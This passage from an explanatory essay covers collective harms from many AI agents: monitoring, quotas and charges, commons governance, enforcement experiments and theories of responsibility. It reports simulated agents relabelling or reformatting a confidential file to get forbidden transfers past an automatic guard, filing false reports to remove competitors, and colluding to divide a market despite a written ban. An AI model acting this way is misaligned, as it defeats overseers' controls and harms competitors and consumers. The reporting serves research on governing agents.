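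Some changes in outcomes would have happened without the agents. A clinic that introduced assistants in October would probably see more failed bookings in December because of winter illness, so it should compare December with earlier Decembers. Such a comparison isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51% of conversations in one week concerned elections or voting, and the company expected political and election-related questions to increase as Election Day approached. An *M*₂ monitor with fixed expected shares might flag that increase as drift. The previous midterms took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so there are no comparable figures from them.

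The harm may also come from the combined activity of several companies' agents, which no single company sees in full. If the clinic's site can answer 100 requests a minute and five companies' assistants send it 125, 25 from each company, the site is overloaded. Each company's own records show its assistants using only a quarter of the capacity.

The clinic can see all 125 requests, but in the example of the ten lenders, nobody can see the overall outcome unless someone matches individual applicants' records across lenders.

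### What monitoring reveals about people

That matching creates a privacy problem. To see whether particular groups are doing worse, the clinic may need to record its patients' ages and disabilities. In the pregnant woman's case, a monitor would have to infer that she was pregnant before it could detect whether three assistants were together revealing her secret.

The findings can cause harm even if they name nobody. A letting agency could learn from a published study of rental enquiries the pattern that led to the second nurse's higher quote. Tamkin and colleagues list group privacy violations among Clio's remaining risks. Anthropic's rules for sharing data with outside researchers cover small, identifiable groups but don't count conclusions about large anonymous populations as a privacy harm. The rules leave wider concerns about group privacy to the design and approval of each study.

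Anthropic reasons that hiding such patterns would defeat the purpose of the research. This is convincing for Anthropic's own example, the finding that some Claude users are looking for jobs. It is less convincing for the nurses, because the letting agency doesn't need to identify any of them. Whoever approves a study should therefore ask who could use the result and against whom.

Published totals can also reveal what the publisher left out. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, with the rest suppressed, so anyone can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation.

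A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the data that Anthropic planned to release, and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that recovered private facts from up to 65% of invented medical conversations, using summaries made by a local copy of Clio. The paper disputes that the Imperial team's audit ruled out such leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack on its own system possible but impractical.

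An institution can repurpose even a secure monitor. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that it could turn the tools for detecting collective discrimination into surveillance of its workers or customers. One safeguard is to collect only what the chosen statistic requires. The clinic can count failed bookings separately for phone, website and assistant without recording anyone's illness.

The lenders can't avoid personal data so easily. An independent body could match their records, publish only the share of applicants whom all ten rejected, and then delete the matched file. Until it deleted the file, it would hold a list of people who couldn't get a loan from any of the ten, which would be valuable to a company selling very expensive credit.

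## Limiting the total: quotas, charges and rules for shared use

When measurements show that agents are using too much of a shared resource, someone has to reduce the total. There are no offenders to block, so any limit has to restrict actions that would be acceptable on their own.

Suppose agents call a shared online service that compares train fares. Each call is worth 10 pence to its user, but it also slows the service for everyone. If agents make *N* calls an hour, the delay costs each caller 0.01 × *N* pence. The surplus from all the calls together is then

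*N* × (10 − 0.01*N*).

| Calls an hour | Delay cost per call (pence) | Net value per call (pence) | Total surplus (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1,875 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 750 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1,875 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under open access, agents keep adding calls as long as each call benefits its own user. Use grows to 1,000 calls and the surplus falls to zero, as profits do in Gordon's fishery. The best total is 500 calls, because one more would bring its sender about 5 pence but cost the other 500 callers 0.01 pence each, or 5 pence in all.

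A charge of 5 pence per call makes the sender pay for that delay, and use stops growing at 500 calls. A quota of 500 calls reaches the same total. It also lets a per-action check catch part of the collective harm, because the 501st call now breaks a rule.

Users keep the surplus of 2,500 pence under a free quota, but under the charge they pay all of it to the service's owner. The charge therefore leaves them no better off than when the service was clogged, unless the owner spends the money on them.

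Economists call a charge for harm to others a Pigouvian tax. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several versions for AI, including taxes on data centres' electricity, on computing operations, and on the text that AI companies sell. These taxes would reduce AI use in general, but they would be the same whether an agent called an idle service or an overloaded one.

### What an overseer has to know

Suppose agents get better at using the results and each call becomes worth 14 pence. The best total is now 700 calls, with a surplus of 4,900 pence. A quota still fixed at 500 blocks useful calls, while a charge still fixed at 5 pence lets use rise to 900. Either mistake reduces the surplus to 4,500 pence. But if the service crashes above 800 calls, only the outdated charge would cause a crash. A quota is therefore safer for anything that can collapse, such as a fish stock.

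The owner could instead set the charge for each call at 0.01 pence times the current number of calls. Use would then settle at 500 calls when a call is worth 10 pence and at 700 when it is worth 14. The owner needs to know only what delay costs, not what the calls are worth. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats congestion in shared AI computing as a problem to be handled with dynamic pricing, which makes agents pay for the delay they cause. One danger is that agents all respond to a price cut at once, like the agents that kept switching together between two servers.

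| Instrument | What the overseer must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | The safe total and the number of users | It goes out of date when either changes |
| Tradable quota | The safe total and who holds each permit | Rich users buy up the permits, or trading costs more than a call is worth |
| Charge | What one more use costs everyone else | Use overshoots when demand grows, and poorer users drop out |
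| Budget that runs down with use | How much use is safe before the budget renews, if it ever does | Early users leave nothing for later ones |
| Queue at the receiving institution | Only its own capacity | Everyone waits, including people with urgent cases |
| Fee at the receiving institution | What a case costs to handle | People with good cases and little money stay away |
| Deliberate variety of models | How similar the models' choices are | The total stays the same, and different models may still make the same mistakes |
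| Instruction to consider the total | The safe total, which the agents must know too | Other agents take what the restrained ones leave |

Trading lets an overseer fix the total without deciding who needs the calls most. If a user whose calls are worth 6 pence sells a permit to one whose calls are worth 14, both can gain and the total stays at 500. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) favours markets because collecting and acting on everyone's preferences can easily be too much for a single coordinator.

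Budgets suit harms that build up over time, such as the loss of privacy from repeated answers about the same person.

A queue requires the least knowledge to run but wastes the most. In the fares example, the delay is a queue, and it eventually stops use from growing, but only after every caller has lost time worth 10 pence. A fee goes to someone who can spend it, whereas nobody gains the time lost in a queue. Queues also work partly because people hate waiting. An agent can wait while its principal sleeps, so a queue may have to become much longer before it deters anyone.

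Variety among agents helps when they act at the same time or make the same choice, as in the two-server experiment. It would not help the fares service, where 1,000 calls from different models cause the same delay as 1,000 from one model.

### Extra identities, rich users and wasted restraint

The owner of the fares service might allow each of 50 agents ten calls. A principal who wants more can run ten copies of an agent and make 100 calls. If everyone does this, the limits permit 5,000 calls, and use returns to 1,000 calls.

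A quota per principal would stop people from getting around a per-agent quota by running more agents, but the resource's owner would have to know who is behind each agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) separates the problem of linking agents to accountable humans from that of telling one AI agent from another, and considers the second much harder. An agent with more computing power can run a larger swarm, and it may be unclear whether the swarm is one agent or thousands, but a quota per principal can be applied without deciding this.

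A flat charge of 5 pence per call also removes the reason for making copies of an agent, because 100 calls cost 500 pence however many agents make them. But someone who can spare only 4 pence can't make an urgent search, while a richer user can pay for one out of curiosity. Giving everyone a few free calls would help poorer users, but it would also restore the reason for making copies, because each extra identity would get its own free calls.

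Another approach is to ration use with credits that nobody can buy. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) draws on research into such credits, called karma, for managing traffic congestion. Someone who spends them on a trivial trip at a busy time has fewer left for an urgent one, whatever their income. A karma system would need a reliable way to identify users, or they could open new accounts whenever their credits ran out.

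Voluntary restraint fails when other users take up the capacity it frees. Suppose the fares service is at 1,000 calls and one developer tells its assistants to make 300 fewer. The delay cost falls by 3 pence, which attracts other users, who soon add 300 calls and bring the total back to 1,000. In the lake with five fishing companies, the restrained companies also lost out to the heavy user.

Telling agents to maximise everyone's welfare can lead them to request more of a shared resource. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents share 100 units of computing power. Each agent could see what all four tasks needed and submitted one request. If the requests added up to more than 100, each agent received a share proportional to its request. With GPT-4.1 Mini, efficiency was 99.7% when agents were told to serve only their own principals. It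 fell to 82.5% when they were told to maximise everyone's welfare, because some agents requested enough for other agents' tasks as well as their own.

A congestion charge raised the figure for the welfare-minded agents to 96.8%, and a cap of 30 units that the agents couldn't see raised it to 95.8%. When they could see the cap, it was only 90.3%. Across all the models, revealing the cap led a few agents that needed less than 30 units to request exactly 30, but telling them to request only what the task needed stopped this. Abdullah X noticed the result for GPT-4.1 Mini after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test. It came from one model in a single-round game.

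### Ostrom's conditions for lasting shared use

Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had sustained, in some cases for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes what the lasting arrangements had in common. Users knew who was entitled to how much, someone monitored use, penalties began small and grew with repeated violations, and most of those affected by the rules could help change them.

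A company can set boundaries on a resource by deciding which of its agents may use it. The owner of a public website often can't tell who is calling, so boundaries there depend on a way to identify callers.

The limit for each user also has to be low enough that the pool survives if everyone takes the maximum. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to $120. They could safely take $60 in total, but the rules allowed each to take $30, so four agents obeying the limit could empty the pool. When all four had equal power, the pool lasted twelve rounds in 90% of runs, averaged over six models. When one agent, the "boss", chose last and could see what the others had taken, the figure fell to 47%, although the boss had the same $30 limit. Removing the boss's limit cut the figure to 23%. A cap on the most powerful user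 therefore seems to help, but the boss still did a lot of damage while obeying it.

**Monitoring.** Software can record every call, which makes use easier to monitor than that of a physical resource such as a lake, but agents must not be able to alter the record. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, an agent had a confidential file that it was not allowed to send to another organisation without approval. One automatic guard checked the file's current label, which the agent could change directly or by reformatting the file. In 96 runs designed to expose this weakness, the agents got a forbidden transfer past the guard 22 times. A guard that checked the original restriction let none through. The equivalent for a quota would be to count use against the principal rather than the account, since an agent may be able to switch accounts.

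**Graduated sanctions.** Harsh penalties can harm the users they are meant to protect. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a fishery. Half the agents in each simulation were "bad", either because of their instructions or because the researchers had trained them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first a single report removed the accused agent. Bad agents filed false reports to remove competitors. When the bad agents were those trained on harmful material, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations, although the researchers had not trained any agent to abuse the reports.

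A small model that checked each report before any agent was removed improved results in every setting. Removing agents whose reports turned out to be false worked very well against some bad agents, but in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because good agents sometimes make mistakes.

The most reliable system gave each agent a credibility score of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

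where *v* is the number of its reports that proved valid, *f* the number that proved false, and *k* the severity of the penalty. With *k* at 3, an agent with four valid reports scores 0.86. One false report lowers that to 0.60, a second to 0.38 and a third to 0.24. Reports from agents with low scores carry little weight, so an honest mistake costs an agent some influence and persistent lying costs it nearly all. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings.

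Agents can write rules and vote on them, as they did in Rehm's fishery. But how a ballot presents a rule can matter as much as its content. Rehm took a rule from one simulation and put several versions of it to repeated votes. When the preview named an agent that the rule would remove immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the rule would remove agents only in a later crisis, and the preview therefore showed no removals, 55% were. A gap remained even when voters could read the full program.

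It is also unclear who should decide the rules. Ostrom's fishers lived under the rules they made, whereas a poor rule for the fares service would mostly affect the agents' principals, who may not know that a vote took place. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) holds that humans should keep legitimate authority over a group's objectives, its priorities and the risks it accepts. Agents could then work out details such as the hourly price within limits that people set.

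### When written rules need enforcement

Two papers with the main title *Institutional AI* provide the clearest test of enforcement. The first proposes a governance graph, a public list of the states an agent can be in, such as "warned" or "suspended", and of what moves it from one to another. The graph is meant to make compliance advantageous even for agents that don't care about the rules.

The second *Institutional AI* paper tests this in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by an agent, repeatedly decide how much of two products to make. They can keep prices high by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product largely to the other. In one version, the agents have no rule against this. In another, their prompts ban it. In the third, a program monitors output and market shares, issues warnings, and then imposes fines that rise from 35% to 75% to 100% of a round's profit. The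 program can also suspend a firm. Firms that return to competing can earn credits that reduce their fines.

| | No rule | Written ban only | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Each version had 90 runs. The ban alone made no reliable difference, and with GPT-5 Mini the average level of market division was higher with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced the average for all six combinations of models, but the program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total.

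In the paper, a penalty deters rule-breaking only if its cost, multiplied by the chance of triggering it, at least equals the gain from breaking the rule. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra £100 and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least £400.

These results probably overstate what enforcement would achieve elsewhere. The program penalised much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure success, so agents could improve the score by avoiding those signs while finding another way to keep prices high. Profits fell, which suggests more competition, but the fines may explain part of the fall. The penalised agents also received a status notice every round, so they had more information as well as stronger incentives.

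Abdullah X's experiment with the confidential file seems to contradict the finding about written rules. Without a rule, agents made forbidden transfers in 46 of 384 runs. Even without enforcement, a short written rule reduced that to 27 and a detailed one to zero. The guard that checked the original restriction also prevented every forbidden transfer, but it had to block attempts in 51 runs. In 44 of those, the agent then finished the task properly.

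Two differences between the tasks could explain the results. An agent with the file could tell from its own action whether it was breaking the rule, and it lost only one point by complying, since the forbidden route was worth 10 points and asking for approval was worth 9. In the market, complying meant giving up much larger profits, and whether the firms had divided the market depended on what both of them did. Collective harm is usually closer to the market case. An agent calling the fares service can't tell whether its call is the 400th or the 900th, so it can't easily tell how to follow an instruction not to overload the service. A written rule might work much better if the service also showed each agent its remaining allowance.

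### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Agents can sometimes create their own incentives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models were told to maximise their own points. The researchers then added ways to support cooperation. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see how new partners had behaved before, hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign a contract that set payments between players.

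In the simplest game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Being selfish always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating would. Suppose the players sign a contract that makes anyone who is selfish give 2 points to the other player. Being selfish towards a cooperative partner now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a selfish one earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the partner does. The transfer works like the 5-pence charge, except that it goes to the person who was harmed.

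In the table, 0% is the result if everyone is selfish and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users moved towards whichever models earned most.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users moved to successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with changing partners | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
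| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

When Willis and colleagues let users copy whoever earned more, large groups sharing a resource did badly. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the same kind of pressure increased cooperation once an arrangement made cooperating profitable. They prove that full cooperation can be a stable outcome under most of these arrangements, including a version of reputation with detailed histories, so reputation's poor result reflects how the models behaved. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

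Unfortunately, reputation is the arrangement that best suits personal assistants, which mostly deal with strangers. The games had only two or three players, who could all vote on a contract. Thousands of agents calling the fares service can't negotiate with one another, but each could accept the owner's terms. The owner could also act as the mediator by deciding who calls when. Someone also has to enforce contracts and mediators' decisions, which the experiment's software did automatically.

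### Testing the institution as well as the model

If the same model divides a market under one set of rules and competes under another, testing the model alone is a poor way to predict what it will do in use. Truong and colleagues therefore argued at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a group of agents together with the rules they work under.

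They focus on sanctions because sanctions give rules consequences, but they don't think more punishment is enough. Enforcement takes a lot of resources, and one penalty can provoke others. They want tests to show whether agents can understand a sanction, whether it is legitimate and proportionate, and whether an agent can recover from it. The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's work show why this matters, since a test with only honest agents would have missed them.

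The proposed tests would vary the model, the task, the type of resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways to repair cooperation after it breaks down. Even five models, four resources, three mixes of agents and three methods of enforcement make 180 combinations, each needing many runs. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such studies quickly become complex and costly, and their own experiments were still under way at the time of the workshop. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tests fewer combinations by keeping the agents and the task fixed and changing only the rule, which also makes it easier to tell what caused a difference.

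All the experiments on rules described here are simulations. Some institutions have set limits in practice, such as STOC's cap on papers and curl's limit on open proposals, but these apply to people who may be using AI. Curl's decision to stop paying for security reports worked rather like a charge. None of these measures had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many submissions would have arrived without them.

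Charges have a longer record outside AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites existing taxes on sugar and alcohol, and research on pollution taxes. But these taxes work on people and firms that notice the price. An agent that pays with its principal's card may ignore a 5-pence charge unless it is instructed to weigh the cost of each call. The owner of a service could test this by charging agents only in randomly chosen weeks, and the clinic could run a similar test by turning assistants away.

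## Deciding who is responsible when no single action was wrong

When quotas or charges fail, the people who lose out will want someone held responsible. Suppose a patient misses an urgent appointment because assistants have overloaded the clinic's booking site. Every assistant kept to the limit on requests, and every user had a good reason to want an earlier slot. Each user can also truthfully say that the site would have failed even without their requests.

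### Parfit's harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, examined this excuse through an imaginary case. A thousand torturers each have one victim and a switch that controls the victim's pain. Each torturer turns the switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that one turn makes, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

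It would be absurd if the torturers had become innocent by dividing the work differently. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The same principle covers two people who shoot and kill a third at the same moment. Together they killed the person, even though neither shot made a difference by itself because the other would have been fatal anyway.

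When Parfit applies this to the torturers, he adds the condition that each must know the facts and believe that enough others will take part. A patient who asks an assistant to look for an earlier appointment usually doesn't know how many others have done the same. The company that developed the assistant may well know, because it has the records.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference to a harm should count as part of the set that causes it. Parfit had proposed that the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose 125 patients each send one request to a site that can answer 100. Any 25 could have prevented the overload by staying away, and there is no reason to pick one group of 25 over another. Parfit later admitted that his membership rules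 left out the acts he wanted to include.

Another approach, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, holds people accountable for joint projects in which they intend to take part. This fits the torturers but not the patients, who have no project in common. Kutz also separates whether someone did wrong from whether they owe something for the harm. In one of his examples, which Nefsky discusses, two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching the drinks. The second friend did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology or some of the cost. Similarly, the law often makes employers pay for damage their employees do at work.

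### The expected harm of one more request

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that we can often condemn a single act without appealing to a group. His example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A shopper who buys a chicken without knowing how many others will do so that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering. Similarly, if every thousandth request to an online service does 1,000 units of harm, each request has an expected harm of 1 unit.

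The shopper's place in the queue doesn't matter. If 67 people each buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, the same number as for 66 buyers. Even the fiftieth buyer could have stayed at home without changing how many crates the butcher ordered.

Kagan accepts that the expected harm is zero for a shopper who knows that exactly 66 others will buy a chicken. Shoppers hardly ever know this, but a company that runs agents may know how busy a website is. Suppose the clinic's site crashes if it gets more than 1,000 requests in a minute, and that a crash does 1,000 units of harm. At night it gets about 50, so one more request does no harm. At eight in the morning, the total might be anywhere from 951 to 1,050, with each number equally likely. One more request then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a crash and an expected harm of 10 units. An agent that knew the load would have a strong reason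 to delay that request until later in the morning, but no reason to delay one at night.

Kagan's argument works only if some single action triggers the harm, and he tries to prove that one always does. Suppose someone asks a torture victim after each turn of the switch whether it hurts. The answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so some turn must change it, and that turn makes a difference the victim can notice. In a separate reply to Kagan, Nefsky objects that some harms may have no precise triggering point. If a village overfishes its lake, there may be no particular fish whose removal leaves the rest unable to recover. Even if an exact boundary exists, people might not notice when the catch crosses it, and Kagan's argument about pain covers only differences that the victim can notice.

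This dispute doesn't matter for many of the harms that agents cause, because each action does a little harm. In the appeals office that receives 95 cases a day, one more appeal adds nearly four days to other people's total waiting time. When a lake holds less than half the fish it can support, every tonne that a boat takes reduces the next season's growth. Unlike the torturers' actions, each of these has an effect we can calculate, although nobody checking them one at a time would see it. The harm alone doesn't make these actions wrong, since a driver with a good case may be justified in causing nearly four days of delay, spread over many people, to correct an unfair fine.

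### One policy and millions of actions

The torturer's excuse is much weaker for the developer of a popular assistant. Suppose 4,000 of the clinic's patients use the same assistant, which checks the calendar every five minutes. Together, their assistants send 800 requests a minute. If the developer changes the interval to 20 minutes, the total falls to 200. That one decision removes 600 requests a minute, whereas a patient who switches off the assistant removes one request every five minutes.

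The developer is like one of Parfit's torturers before they changed their method, when each turned a single victim's switch a thousand times. We can condemn that torturer without a theory of group wrongdoing because one person made all the turns. Parfit makes a related point about small risks. An engineer might ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail today, but not if the same component is in many nuclear reactors and runs every day. Similarly, a developer whose assistants send millions of requests can't treat the effect of each as negligible.

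This argument weakens as the market is split among more companies. In the earlier example, five companies' assistants each sent 25 requests a minute to a site that could answer 100, so any one company could have ended the overload by stopping. If ten companies send 12.5 each, the total is still 125, but if one stops, 112.5 remain. That helps if the site just leaves the excess requests unanswered. If the site crashes whenever it gets more than 100, stopping achieves nothing, and each company again has the torturer's excuse. Other users may also take up the capacity that a company frees, as they did in the fares example.

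Responsibility is even harder to assign when users give their own instructions. Suppose the developer sets the interval to 20 minutes but lets users change it, and a tenth of the 4,000 patients choose one minute. Those 400 people send 400 requests a minute, over two thirds of the traffic, while the other 3,600 send 180. The developer could still reduce the total to 260 by refusing any interval shorter than five minutes, but it could not impose that limit on people who run a freely available model on their own computers.

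### Harms that nobody could have prevented alone

Computer scientists have tried to define responsibility precisely enough to check for it when designing a system. They start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described and criticised this principle. In the formal version, a party is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A *responsibility gap* is a harmful outcome for which nobody meets this test.

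*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives the example of three factories beside three lakes, A, B and C. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes. The first can use A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If two factories choose the same lake, the fish in it die. When all three choose at the same time, none can guarantee that the fish will survive, so no factory is ever responsible. Having the factories choose in turn helps only in some cases.

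| First factory | Second factory | What the third can do | Who is responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Save the fish by choosing C | The third factory |
| A | C | Nothing | Nobody |
| B | B | Nothing | Nobody |
| B | C | Save the fish by choosing A | The third factory |

Giving one company control of several factories can close the responsibility gap, depending on which factories it controls. A company that runs the second and third factories can always save the fish, but one that runs the first and second can't, because the third factory may still dump its waste in a lake that already contains some.

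The definition is better at identifying who had control than who was at fault, so it doesn't always match our sense of blame. In the second row, many people would blame the second factory, which removed the last chance of saving the fish. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people who all vote to kill a cat. No single vote could have saved it, so nobody is responsible under the definition, though most people would blame all three. Someone who did nothing wrong can also be responsible under the definition. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light, as drivers are legally expected to, and is hit by a lorry too heavy to stop. The first driver counts as responsible because driving on would have prevented the collision, but the lorry driver doesn't.

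Collective harms differ in whether any one participant could have prevented them. When thousands of small developers' assistants overload a site, no developer could have prevented it alone, so there is a gap in responsibility. When ten lenders all reject the same applicant, any one of them could have prevented the exclusion by saying yes, so all ten are responsible. Similarly, if an outsider needed one fact each from a pregnant woman's sister, colleague and friend to guess her secret, all three are responsible because any of them could have prevented it by withholding their fact.

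Jiang and Naumov call this second situation diffusion of responsibility and regard it as a defect, because each party can blame the others. Mohsen and Naumov see an advantage in it, because one party can prevent the harm if another fails. They define *peer oversight* as an arrangement in which every harmful outcome has at least a chosen number of responsible parties. They prove that if any division of control achieves this for a given number, a division among only that many parties can also achieve it, and they give an efficient method for finding one.

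A cap can have the same effect. Suppose the clinic limits each of the five companies to 25 requests a minute. Each company can now prevent an overload by sending nothing, because the other four can send at most 100 between them. All five are therefore responsible if the site fails. With a limit of 30, the other four could send 120, so no company could be sure of preventing an overload alone, and the gap in responsibility would return. But the test doesn't account for the users a company would abandon by sending nothing.

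Larger systems are hard to check for gaps. Thirty yes-or-no decisions, taken in turn, can end in more than a billion ways. A program can quickly check a complete diagram of these possibilities, but the diagram soon becomes too large to draw, so engineers would normally describe the system with a short formula instead. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking such a formula for gaps is "Π₃-complete", which puts it among problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. It is hard because the program must determine whether, for every harmful sequence of decisions, someone had an alternative that would have prevented the harm whatever the later parties did.

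That result concerns the worst case, and arithmetic is enough for a simple cap. Adding another decision-maker may not close a gap. In many American states, a prisoner sentenced to death gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, neither is responsible for the execution under the definition, because the governor can't overrule the board and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency by agreeing. A rule that agents stop only when both the developer and the clinic agree would have the same flaw.

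### Breach, cause and market share

To win a negligence claim over the missed appointment, the patient has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care (a breach) and that this failure caused the harm. No single request looks careless, so the patient would do better to challenge the developer's decision to release an assistant with no limit on the total traffic its copies could send to one site. The developer might reply that nobody could have foreseen the overload, but that defence is much weaker once a clinic has complained.

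The usual test for cause is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. When five companies share the traffic equally, each company's breach meets this test, but when ten do and the site crashes, none does. American courts have long made an exception for cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, which is much like Parfit's case of the two shooters. That exception is harder to extend to contributions that would each have been harmless alone.

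*Market-share liability* is another way to assign responsibility. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California heard a case about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages and that was linked to cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES, and Judith Sindell couldn't find out which had made the pills her mother took. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills.

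Traffic logs could similarly show each company's share of the requests to the clinic, and a company that sent 20% of them could pay 20% of the damages. But Sindell accused every company of selling a dangerous drug, while each of the assistants' requests was acceptable on its own. Market shares help a court divide the damages for a wrong, but they don't establish that anyone committed one. American courts have also rarely applied the doctrine to other products.

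Shares are a poor guide to what each party should do, as another of Parfit's examples shows. Four people can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth could save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth person joins the four, each person's share is 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten, but the ten people elsewhere die needlessly. Similarly, telling every company to cut its traffic by a fifth may do more harm than asking for a larger cut from one company whose users can easily wait.

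### Suing as a group

In an American *class action*, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. This can help when a harm shows up only in statistics. Suppose an agent recommends an expensive insurance policy to 800 customers, and experts show that an honest agent would have recommended it to only 600. About 200 people have lost money, but nobody can tell which ones, partly because the agent might have answered the same customer differently on another day. If each lost $400, a court could divide the $80,000 total equally, giving each of the 800 customers $100. Most would receive money they weren't owed, and the victims would get only a quarter of their loss, but the company would pay for the harm it did. Legal scholars have proposed this solution for toxic chemicals that raise the rate of cancer, though American courts have been reluctant to adopt it.

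A class action is easier to bring if one AI system dealt with every customer, because they can all point to the same flaw. But if the system tailored each conversation, the company can argue that the customers' cases are too different to belong in one class.

A class action also normally combines claims that its members could each have made alone. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of little-known books without permission. Leaving out any one book would have made no difference to the company's profits, but without any of them the model would not have been good enough to sell. No single author can show that the company profited from their book, although the authors together can. American law has no general rule that lets a class win on that basis, so legislators or courts would have to create one.

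European countries rely more on *representative actions*, which approved organisations bring on behalf of consumers. An EU directive that has applied since 2023 lets these organisations ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without getting permission from individual consumers or proving that those consumers lost money. The directive also covers breaches of the AI Act. In 2022, the EU's highest court confirmed that a German consumer organisation could challenge Facebook's handling of personal data without a request from any user.

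Compensation is more difficult, because someone must eventually work out who is entitled to it. In some countries a collective lawsuit covers only people who opt in, while in others it covers everyone who doesn't opt out. Under a Dutch opt-out law, a foundation sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking on behalf of 10 million internet users. Those users know they use the internet, but the people whom the advertiser labelled as likely to change jobs may not know about the label, and may be impossible to find and compensate. A court order to stop the practice would still protect them. Workers and small businesses may get neither compensation nor a court order, because the directive covers only consumers.

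Both kinds of action make it practical to enforce existing rules. If every company obeyed those rules, people suing as a group still have no breach to sue over.

### Who can control what

The main candidates for responsibility are the agent's developer, the deployer (an organisation that puts agents to work, such as an employer), the user, and the platform the agents act on, such as the clinic's booking site.

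| Party | What it can control | What it usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Default settings, maximum rates, and how all its agents retry after a failure | Rivals' agents and models that people run themselves |
| Deployer | How many agents it runs, their tasks and their budgets | The design of the model and other organisations' agents |
| User | The request, its urgency and any change to the defaults | The total, which the user can't see |
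| Platform | Access, prices and the total load it accepts | How many people need the service, and what agents do elsewhere |

The clinic can always prevent an overload by turning requests away, so it is responsible in the formal sense. Like the driver at the yellow light, it may not be to blame, because some requests come from patients who urgently need a doctor. A common principle in the economics of law puts the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Here that may be the developer with the most traffic, which could spread its assistants' requests over the day with little inconvenience to users. Jiang and Naumov similarly think responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now.

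Users are usually the least responsible because they know least about the agents' combined effect. A user who shortens the interval between requests to one minute after the assistant has warned that the site is struggling has less of an excuse. An employer that gives the same instruction to 500 agents has even less of an excuse, because its decision alone could make a noticeable difference.

The ten lenders have no shared platform that could limit the harm, and none knew that the other nine had refused. Making them all liable for the exclusion would encourage them to lend to people who can't repay. It would be more reasonable to hold each lender responsible for what it controls, such as relying on a single credit score for people with little credit history, and to assign someone else to find out how many people no lender will accept.

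## Whether oversight should judge population-level outcomes

Counting the people whom every lender rejects helps them only if someone has the authority to act on the count. Acting on it would mean intervening against lenders that have each followed their rules, and people disagree about whether any overseer should have that power.

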